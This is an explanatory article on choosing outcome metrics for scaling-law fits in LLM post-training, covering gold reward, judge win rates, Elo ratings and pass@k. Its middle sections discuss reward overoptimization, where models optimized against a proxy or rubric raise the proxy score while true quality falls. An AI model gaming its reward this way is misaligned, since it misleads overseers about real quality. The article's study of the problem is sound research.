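# Choosing the outcome metric when fitting scaling laws to post-training

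## What a post-training scaling fit is and what it can be fitted to

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training is all later training, which turns this predictor into a system that follows instructions, holds a conversation or works through a mathematics problem. A scaling fit is a curve with a few parameters that researchers fit to results at several scales and then extend to predict the results of a larger run. Researchers largely agree on which quantity to fit for pretraining but not for post-training, where the same run can seem to speed up, climb steadily or stall depending on the quantity they plot.

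### The stages of post-training

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, divides it into three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which one people preferred. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, something scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

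The score in RL can come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to build InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked model outputs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used RL to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, still uses a learned reward model for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer by comparing it with a known one or running tests. Researchers call RL scored this way RL with verifiable rewards.

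*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order for reasoning models as SFT, then an optional preference stage, then RL with verifiable rewards. Researchers have to specify which stage a fit covers, because results at one stage predict results at the next poorly. In one of the paper's setups, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL.

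### What a scaling fit does

According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a scaling law should let a team use small experiments to answer three questions about a large run: how well the model will perform, how to divide the compute budget between model size and data, and which settings to use. The paper's experiments used game-playing agents, but the procedure is the same for language models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later measurements fell close to the curve. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) notes that pretraining fits help a team choose the configuration of its one big run, while RL fits mostly help it choose which training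 recipe to run for longer.

The horizontal axis shows how much training or optimization the model has had, which can be measured in several ways. Khatri and colleagues use GPU-hours, the time that graphics processors spend on the run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a commercial model, uses training steps. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters both by compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and by number of training examples. The larger models did better throughout for the same number of examples, but for the same compute the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because a smaller model gets through more steps.

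Studies of reward models often plot results against KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to a response, averaged over the trained model's responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses it for both RL and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training of the language model. The natural axis for best-of-n is n, which converts to KL divergence by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples come to about 6 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). For a comparable amount of optimization, RL moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did. Gao and colleagues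 therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, although it gives clean trends within one method.

### Why pretraining has a natural metric and post-training has none

Pretraining fits use next-token loss, also called cross-entropy: the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers this number directly, and researchers measure the same number on text they have held back. It also has an exact meaning. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the identity:

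loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's

The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove, and the KL term is the part of the loss that a better model can still reduce. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that loss follows a power law plus a constant, L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, where x is model size, data or compute. They interpreted the constant L∞ as an estimate of the entropy, but could not obtain a meaningful estimate for natural language. Still, computing the loss does not require choosing a judge or a rival model.

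After pretraining the goal changes, and next-token loss can get worse while responses get better. Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 epochs (passes through the data). Loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first epoch, yet further epochs improved both the reward-model score and human preference ratings. *LIMA* (2023) reports the same pattern on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, where perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose while ChatGPT's ratings of the responses improved. *LIMA* ended up selecting its checkpoint by hand with 50 validation examples. Loss can still help with prediction. Kang and colleagues found that loss on held-out reasoning examples helped forecast results after RL. But loss is then a clue to the outcome people want, which they still have to measure some other way.

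Reward in RL is not a reliable metric for a scaling fit. Zheng and colleagues note that designers often build rewards ad hoc from heuristics or domain knowledge, so average reward need not change smoothly as an agent learns. In the games they studied, average reward extrapolated badly, while a rating built from win rates between agents extrapolated well. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, calls RL scaling laws messier and more bespoke than those for pretraining, including in what they measure.

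### Four families of outcome metric

Gold reward is the score from a separate reference reward model, which stands in for true quality and is not directly optimized in training. Proxy reward is the score that training does optimize. Gao and colleagues used this pair because curve fitting needs more human labels than they could afford. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used those labels to train and test proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They modelled gold reward as a function of KL divergence and found that it rose and then fell as optimization against a proxy continued. A score on fresh prompts is gold only if it comes from a different model than the one that training optimizes. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score leaves every comparison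 unchanged, so Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average score to zero.

A judge win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, usually another language model, prefers a model's response to a baseline's. The rate depends on the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues used human labelers as judges, who preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The rate also depends on the judge, since the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Some studies convert win rates into Elo ratings, scores on an unbounded scale whose differences predict win probabilities.

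Benchmark accuracy, or pass@1, is the probability that one attempt solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. Khatri and colleagues measured it every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out mathematics prompts, with 16 attempts at each to reduce noise. The height of the accuracy curve depends on which problems are in the set. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on chess puzzles in five grades of difficulty. It left the hardest grade out of its averages because the models rarely solved those puzzles, and including them would have lowered every point on the curves.

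Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, again averaged over problems. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, each problem contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with p = 0.01 contributes 0.01 to pass@1 but 0.63 to pass@100, so at large k the metric responds mainly to problems the model seldom solves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both metrics before and after RL on mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, one model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the same model's pass@1 rose but its pass@k at large k fell.

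| Metric | Range | Zero point | Depends on, besides the model | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | Unbounded | A convention, often the starting model's average | Reference reward model, prompts | Quality, as the reference model scores it |
| Judge win rate | 0 to 1 | Baseline wins every comparison; parity is 0.5 | Baseline, judge and its instructions, prompts | Preference over this rival |
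| Benchmark accuracy (pass@1) | 0 to 1 | No problem solved; guessing can score above this | Item difficulty, answer checker, sampling settings | Reliability on one try |
| Pass@k | 0 to 1 | No problem solved in k tries | k, item difficulty, answer checker, sampling settings | Coverage within k tries |

### Same ranking, different curve

A monotone transform changes the distances between a metric's scores but keeps their order. For example, a pass rate p can be converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 onto an unbounded scale. An invented model's pass rate goes 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% as compute grows tenfold at each step. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate rises faster and then more slowly, the log-odds rise in a straight line from −2 to 2, and −log(1 − p), the negative logarithm of the failure rate, accelerates throughout. All three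 scales rank the five checkpoints identically, but the choice of scale can change conclusions about slope, acceleration or levelling off. The dispute over whether large models gain abilities suddenly is partly about this.

Gold reward and win rate are related in a similar way. In the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first. A response that scores 1, 2 or 3 points higher than a fixed comparison response therefore wins with probability 73%, 88% or 95%, so the win rate levels off even when reward rises steadily.

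Published fits differ in this respect too. Khatri and colleagues fit pass rate against log compute with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. Tan and colleagues use the failure rate (1 minus the pass rate), which they call "test loss", and find a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The difference in scale explains only part of this contrast. If extended far enough, the straight line approaches a failure rate of zero, whereas the sigmoid for Khatri and colleagues' best recipe levels off at a pass rate of 0.61. Changing the scale would not remove this ceiling, because when a pass rate levels off at 0.61, its log-odds level off too.

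On a single problem, pass@k is a transform of pass@1, but a benchmark's pass@k can't be computed from its average pass@1 because the transform is applied to each problem before averaging. Suppose model A solves half the problems with probability 0.9 and the rest never, while model B solves every problem with probability 0.2. A leads on pass@1 by 45% to 20%, but B leads on pass@16 by 97% to 50%. Switching from pass@1 to pass@k can therefore change the models' ranking as well as the shape of the scaling curve. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, pass@1 kept rising with more RL while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. Someone using pass@1 would put more compute into RL, while someone using pass@16 would often put it into pretraining.

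### The order of decisions

A team first decides what claim the fit should support, because the claim determines the metric. For example, pass@k is useful if the team's coding agent can run tests and try again, but the team needs pass@1 if users see only one answer. The team then sets the rest of the measurement (the reference model or judge, its instructions, the baseline and the problem set) and keeps it the same for every run in the study. Changing any of it partway through would move the data points even if the models had not changed.

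The next step is to choose a curve and a horizontal axis. A good fit to the existing points is weak evidence for the chosen curve. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. Both forms fitted well, with an average R² above 0.99. When they continued training to step 350, one run stayed closer to the line and the other flattened as the sigmoid predicted.

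The team then chooses the transform, which affects the fit as well as the plot. Least squares minimizes distances, so changing the scale changes which points count most. If the claim concerns repeated attempts, the team must also choose k, preferably to match the number of attempts users will make. Finally, the team checks the fit by predicting its largest runs before including them, and by refitting on another reasonable scale to see whether the conclusion holds. Researchers on well-being surveys face the same problem with answers on a numbered scale, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) recommends that they routinely report whether their results hold under monotone transforms of the outcome.

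## Fitting a gold reward

Gold reward is a convenient outcome metric because one fixed model can score every response from every run. Gao and colleagues introduced this method to study Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They wanted to know how much a language model can be optimized against a reward model before its true quality falls, and whether a fitted curve could predict when that happens.

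### A reward model in place of human raters

Human judgments were too expensive for fitting scaling laws. Each comparison of two responses yields one vote, so estimating a preference probability takes many votes, especially when the responses are close in quality. A scaling fit needs such an estimate at every point on every curve. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 votes, so ten curves of ten points each would take 250,000.

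Gao and colleagues therefore used the InstructGPT reward model as the gold model, in place of human labelers. The language model, which had 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of the comparisons for validation and trained the proxy reward models on the rest. Then they optimized the language model against each proxy, using RL or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. They also tried sampling the labels according to the gold model's confidence, which resembles human labeling more closely, but the results were noisier.

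The proxies were all smaller than the gold model, some by a factor of 2,000. The usual reason for this gap, given in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), is that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, and using a small proxy for a large gold model simulates that limitation.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fit gold reward against d, the square root of KL divergence. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With R for the gold reward gained since the start, and natural logarithms throughout, the two forms are:

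best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a controls the initial rise, and b controls the later decline. Their values depend on the method and can depend on the proxy. Both forms are linear in a and b, so ordinary least squares with no intercept is enough to fit them.

The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1. The reward from picking the best of n responses should therefore grow roughly as √KL, which explains the early rise in proportion to d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds a theory of reward optimization on this idea of choosing among random draws with imperfect information.

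Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. Gao and colleagues label their plot of predicted maximum scores a/2b, but that is the peak's position rather than its height. For RL, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1, and its height is b·d at that point.

A best-of-n curve with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 (illustrative values) peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats, or about 147 samples, and the gain is 0.80. The gain falls to 0.76 by n = 1,000 and to 0.53 by n = 60,000. An RL curve with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 peaks at log d = 2, or d = 7.4, where the KL divergence is 55 nats and the gain is 1.48. The RL peak is much more sensitive to fitting error because its position depends exponentially on a/b. If the true b were 10% higher, the best-of-n peak would move from 4 nats to 3.3,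 but the RL peak would move from 55 to 32.

Another weakness of the RL form is its infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the new form extrapolated substantially worse. A power law needed a third coefficient. They kept the original form and warned that it probably fails near the starting point.

The researchers chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL. It accurately predicted the results when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This extended n sixtyfold but increased d, the variable in the formula, by only about 30%. For RL, they fitted the curve to low KL values and checked it at higher ones, which is a weaker test because they had not fixed the form in advance.

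As the proxies grew, the coefficient b shrank smoothly for both methods, and for RL the same value of a fit every proxy size. These trends make it possible to predict the peak for a proxy size that nobody has trained. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of training data, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Aouad and colleagues have since proposed such a rule. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak gold gain grows linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form fitted with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Plain log M reached 0.990, too close to choose between the two logarithmic forms for that proxy, but √(log M) predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies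 when the labels were free of noise. Under either form, returns to more comparisons diminish quickly. According to the theory, the allowed KL divergence should grow only as fast as log M.

### When gold reward does not fall

True reward doesn't always rise and then fall when the proxy is wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews work on inference-time methods such as best-of-n, where true reward can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. In Gao's formulas, a peak exists only if b is positive.

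Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the set-up with newer models and mostly saw a plateau. Under RL with a KL penalty, which subtracts reward as the model moves away from its starting point, gold reward stopped improving but fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty, and a run with a weaker penalty did show a small decline. Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their RL without a penalty. When they added one, gold reward at a given KL divergence did not change, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

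Wang and colleagues also found no decline under best-of-n, but they stopped at n = 256, or 4.5 nats. A curve with a small b would still be rising there, so their result is compatible with Gao's form but does little to test it.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) did see the decline with newer models under most of their baseline RL methods.

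| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Gold reward under optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, from InstructGPT | 3M to 3B | Rises, then falls, under both methods |
| Dai and colleagues | 8B, Llama 3 | 774M to 2.7B | Falls under most baseline RL methods |
| Wang and colleagues | Two of 8B, averaged | 1B to 1.7B | Levels off under RL with a KL penalty; no fall under best-of-n to n = 256 |
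| Aouad and colleagues | 70B, Llama 3.3 | 0.6B to 4B | Best-of-n peak rises with √(log M) |

If gold reward is still rising at the end of a team's data, the team can fit either formula and compute a peak, but the peak's position will depend on which formula it chose.

### Setting the zero and the unit

Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average score to 0 for every reward model. The formulas would not fit otherwise, because both give R = 0 at d = 0. The shift is harmless, since, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, best-of-n against a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant can't make true reward decline.

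They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation of gold score. The proxies' training labels recorded only which response had the higher gold score, so a near tie counted as much as a clear win, and the sizes of the proxies' score differences were inaccurate. To correct this, the researchers also rescaled the proxy scores using validation labels that included the gold model's confidence. This put proxy and gold scores on comparable scales, which is necessary for measuring the gap between them.

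Normalized gold rewards can't be compared directly across studies that normalize them differently. Wang and colleagues compute their standard deviation from the pooled outputs of three starting models. Aouad and colleagues center each prompt on its average response and divide by a fixed reference value from a different gold model. A gain of 1.5 in one paper may therefore be a smaller improvement than a gain of 1.0 in the other.

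Setting every model's starting gold score to zero can also mislead within a single study. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from optimization, so starting both curves at zero makes the better model look worse.

Multiplying all gold scores by a constant multiplies a and b equally, so a/b and the position of the peak don't change. Two studies that use the same optimization method can therefore at least compare where their peaks fall, even if their gold scores are in different units. Publishing the standard deviation used for scaling also helps, because readers can then convert a gain back into log-odds of preference if the gold model was trained on preference pairs.

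### What the proxy score hides

Gao and colleagues also tried to fit the proxy score but found no satisfactory fit. Under best-of-n, the proxy score is nearly linear in d but bends slightly, and a linear fit did not work well. The forms that fit gold reward gave much lower values of b for best-of-n and, when extrapolated to higher KL divergence, consistently underestimated the proxy score.

The direction of the gold reward curve matters more than the failed fit. Gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. A team that fitted only the proxy score it was optimizing would have seen steady progress and had no reason to stop.

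The same thing happens when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a model checks a response against. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the gold score had fallen below that peak, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

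Plotting both curves shows the gap between proxy and gold reward. Wang and colleagues also summarize the gap as a single number, 1 minus the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain. It is 0 when gold reward rises as much as proxy reward and 1 when gold reward doesn't rise at all. In their RL experiments it ended between 0.41 and 0.66, even though gold reward hardly fell. The number is unstable when the proxy gain is small, so they compute it only once the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations.

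Average scores can still miss some of the disagreement between proxy and gold reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that their differences matter most on high-reward responses, which influence training the most, so it compares whole score distributions.

### Whether a model can serve as the gold standard

Gold reward is the output of a trained network, and its errors on heavily optimized text are unknown. Dai and colleagues measured such errors in a proxy. On responses that resembled its training data, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two responses was better 75.9% of the time. Agreement fell to 58.1% on responses containing tokens that the training data did not support, and RL produced such responses increasingly often. A gold model also has limited training data, so it probably has a similar weakness on some text.

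How much the gold model's errors distort the fit depends on whether the proxy shares them. If the errors are unrelated to what the proxy rewards, they mostly add noise. But if both models overrate long answers, for example, gold reward keeps rising after people would have begun to object, and the fitted peak comes too late. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human raters. They also note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

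In an example from their paper, the gold model scores a wrong answer above the correct one. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. One riddle is weak evidence about an average over many prompts, but if such errors become more common as optimization continues, averaging won't remove them.

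Gold reward is useful because it is fixed, easy to collect at scale and continuous. The same response gets the same score in every run, so a change in the curve has to come from the language model. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all, which is too many for a panel of people to rate. A continuous score also registers slight improvements that a vote between two responses would often miss. For some questions, the gold model doesn't have to be right. Examples are how quickly a small proxy diverges from a larger target, and how that depends on the proxy's size and data. These questions are only about the relation between two models, but a claim that users will prefer the result needs evidence from users.

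People are also less consistent than models, which could change the curve. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, trained reward models on several kinds of labels. Human labels and simulated labels with added noise both led to overoptimization, but GPT-4 labels without added noise did not. A labeler with little noise can therefore make optimization look safer than it is. The rule for data size seems less sensitive to noise. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of their labels, the R² of the fit for their smallest proxy fell only from 0.992 to 0.951.

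Recent papers mostly check gold scores against other models. The scores from Wang and colleagues' two gold models correlated at 0.925 on the starting models' outputs, and the two models chose the same response in 91.4% of calibration pairs. Judges from other model families agreed with the gold choice in 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a gold model that gives verdicts on pairs instead of scores. The paper reports 79% agreement between those verdicts and labels derived from Reddit votes on human-written stories, but cautions that this doesn't establish agreement on optimized text.

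Even if the gold reward agrees with the judges at the start, it may not later. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with a gold-based one on a small share of suspicious responses during training. The final gold reward was 1.67 standard deviations with or without these audits, but the win rate over the starting model, according to the judges, rose from 66.6% without them to 73.1% with them. At least one of the two measures was therefore incomplete. The researchers relied on the judges for these runs because a gold model used in training is no longer a neutral evaluator.

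*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) is the closest test against human ratings. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and in the main tests treated one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' average as the gold standard. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, rather than generating new text, and tracked the human rating of the reweighted set. The form they derive, A√KL + B·KL, is Gao's best-of-n curve with B in place of −b. They estimated the coefficients on 30% of the items and used them to predict the gain on the rest. Including the B·KL term cut the average error by 34% for summaries and 26% for translations. For stories it cut the error by 6%, too little to distinguish from chance.

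This supports the shape of the curve near its origin with real human ratings, but the KL divergences were too small to confirm the decline. The main comparisons by Choi and colleagues stop at 0.10 and a wider sweep on the summaries stops at 0.20, while best-of-n with only two samples reaches 0.19. A team could test the decline without collecting human votes along the whole curve by fitting gold reward first, then asking people to compare the checkpoint at the fitted peak with the starting model and with the final one. At 2,500 votes per comparison, that takes 5,000 votes.

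## Fitting judge win rates and Elo ratings

Teams without a gold reward model often fit judge win rates instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fits win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for gold reward. The fit was fairly good, but unlike a gold reward, a win rate is bounded between 0 and 100% and depends on the opponent. Elo ratings remove the bounds but require some assumptions about the judge.

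### Win rates in the gold-reward formula

Direct alignment algorithms are preference optimization methods that need no separate reward model. They train the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. If x is this relative gain in log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient that controls how far the model can move from the starting model, direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes −log σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). IPO minimizes (x − 1)², and SLiC minimizes the larger of 0 and 1 − x.

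These methods produce no proxy score to plot against quality. The closest substitutes are the training loss and the share of preference pairs that the trained model orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between either one and the win rate among models of the same size, so they had to measure the outcome separately.

They trained open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using all three algorithms and seven values of the coefficient, for 63 configurations in total. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset. Under every algorithm the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, although it hardly fell for the largest model trained with IPO. Many runs had their highest win rate after only a quarter of the training data.

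The researchers fitted Gao's formula for RL, R(d) = d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of KL divergence and R is now the win rate. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so most of the improvement may come from taking the square root. A quadratic in d with no constant term is also Gao's best-of-n formula, so the researchers could not tell from the win rates which of Gao's two forms applies, probably because the measurements were too noisy. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

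The formula also starts at zero, which suits a shifted gold reward, but the starting model's win rate is usually well above zero, since even a mediocre summarizer sometimes beats the summary in the dataset. The formula is unbounded too, so it predicts a negative win rate far enough past the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues print the formula without a constant, and do not say whether they subtracted the starting win rate before fitting. If they did not, a and b partly describe how good the model was before training. A team that wants to reuse the approach can measure the starting win rate w₀ and fit one of these:

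win rate = w₀ + d(a − b·log d)

log-odds of winning = log(w₀/(1 − w₀)) + d(a − b·log d)

The log-odds version keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. It is also closer to what Gao and colleagues fitted, because score differences in a reward model trained on preferences are log-odds. If the starting model wins 30% of comparisons, a gain of 1 on this scale raises its win rate to 54%, and a second gain of 1 raises it to 76%.

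### From win rates to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Researchers estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Elo ratings are the same strengths rescaled, with one unit of θ equal to 400/ln 10 (about 174) Elo points. A win rate p corresponds to a rating difference of 400·log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). As with gold reward, the zero point is a convention.

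| Win rate | Odds | Rating difference | Standard error with 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 191 | 13 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 382 | 18 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 | 55 |

Raising the win rate from 50% to 75% triples the odds of winning, and so does raising it from 75% to 90%. Each step therefore adds 191 Elo points, although the first is a gain of 25 percentage points and the second a gain of 15. Near 0% or 100%, small changes in the win rate become large changes in the rating. Going from 50% to 51% adds 7 points, while going from 98% to 99% adds 122. A model that wins every comparison has no finite rating unless the researchers add a small penalty on extreme ratings.

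With a single baseline, the Elo rating is the win rate on a different scale and adds no information. Its advantage is that it has no ceiling, so steady improvement can appear as a straight line. With several opponents, the Elo model also combines all the results into one rating per checkpoint and predicts matchups that nobody has run.

### How the baseline bends the curve

Suppose a model gains 100 Elo points every time its training compute grows tenfold. The following table gives its win rate against three invented baselines, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds.

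| Model's rating | Against a weak baseline (−200) | Against a middling baseline (200) | Against a strong baseline (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 3% |
| 100 | 85% | 36% | 5% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 300 | 95% | 64% | 15% |
| 400 | 97% | 76% | 24% |

Against the weak baseline, the model seems to be approaching a limit, as its gains shrink from 9 percentage points to 2. Against the strong baseline, it seems to make hardly any progress at first and then accelerate. If a team fitted a saturating curve to the weak-baseline column, the ceiling they estimated would come from the metric rather than the training method.

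Published scores bend in the same way. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) lists scores from WildBench, where an AI judge compares each model with three reference models. The score is positive when the judge tends to prefer the model and negative when it tends to prefer the reference. The gap between two weak models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, is 23 points when the reference is Llama 2 70B but only 9 when it is the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The pattern reverses for stronger models. From Mistral Large to GPT-4o, the gap is 34 points against Llama 2 and 48 against GPT-4 Turbo.

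Converting the win rates to Elo would straighten all three columns of the invented table, but it can't recover information missing from the comparisons. If the baseline beats two models on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero, even if one is better than the other. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives this as one reason to rate models against several opponents instead of a fixed baseline.

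The same problem occurs with human judges. *The Progress Illusion* ranked models by their results against a single reference model, using 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Kendall's τ between these rankings and the site's official Bradley-Terry ranking was only 0.40 to 0.58, where 1 means that two rankings order every pair alike and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. A version of GPT-4 Turbo was the worst of the ten references overall, although it had the most votes. It was the best reference for ranking the top quarter of models but a poor one for the rest.

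That suggests choosing a baseline about as strong as the models under test. The rule was less reliable for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with an AI judge, where baselines from the weakest quarter of models gave the smallest ranking errors. A scaling fit needs the distances between models as well as their ranking, and win rates are most informative about those distances when the baseline is near the middle of the range the team expects to cover. If the range is wide, it is safer to use several baselines spread across it, some of which can be earlier checkpoints from the same study.

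### Whether one rating predicts every matchup

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single strength per competitor explains all the results, so if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C by a margin that follows from the other two. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing every pair of 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The paper averaged the judge's preferences over both orders of each pair of responses, because AI judges often favor a response for its position.

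In one example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each win half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Elo model, GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. These rates correspond to a predicted lead of 131 Elo points and an observed lead of 164. An error of 33 points doesn't matter much in a study whose runs span 500 points, but it could reverse a comparison between two similar training recipes.

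The researchers found no cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) across the whole set, but one appeared when they used only one randomly ordered judgment per pair. Rankings were less stable than the absence of cycles suggests. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of these changes in rank are probably sampling noise among nearly tied models.

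On single instructions, the judge was inconsistent most often when comparing models of similar quality. Its preferences were non-transitive on 8.5% of instructions for three closely matched models and on 4.0% for three well-separated ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was above 20% whichever models it compared. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers treated near-ties. When they stopped counting preferences between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, the rate for the closely matched models fell to 2.9%. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced its position bias but produced more non-transitive preferences.

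Xu, Ruis and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 85.4% with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 81.4% for AlpacaEval's. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models, so a study with hundreds of checkpoints would need a great many. The researchers also describe a tournament with fewer pairings, which matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength. It needs about log₂ M pairings to add a model to M already ranked, and it performed nearly as well.

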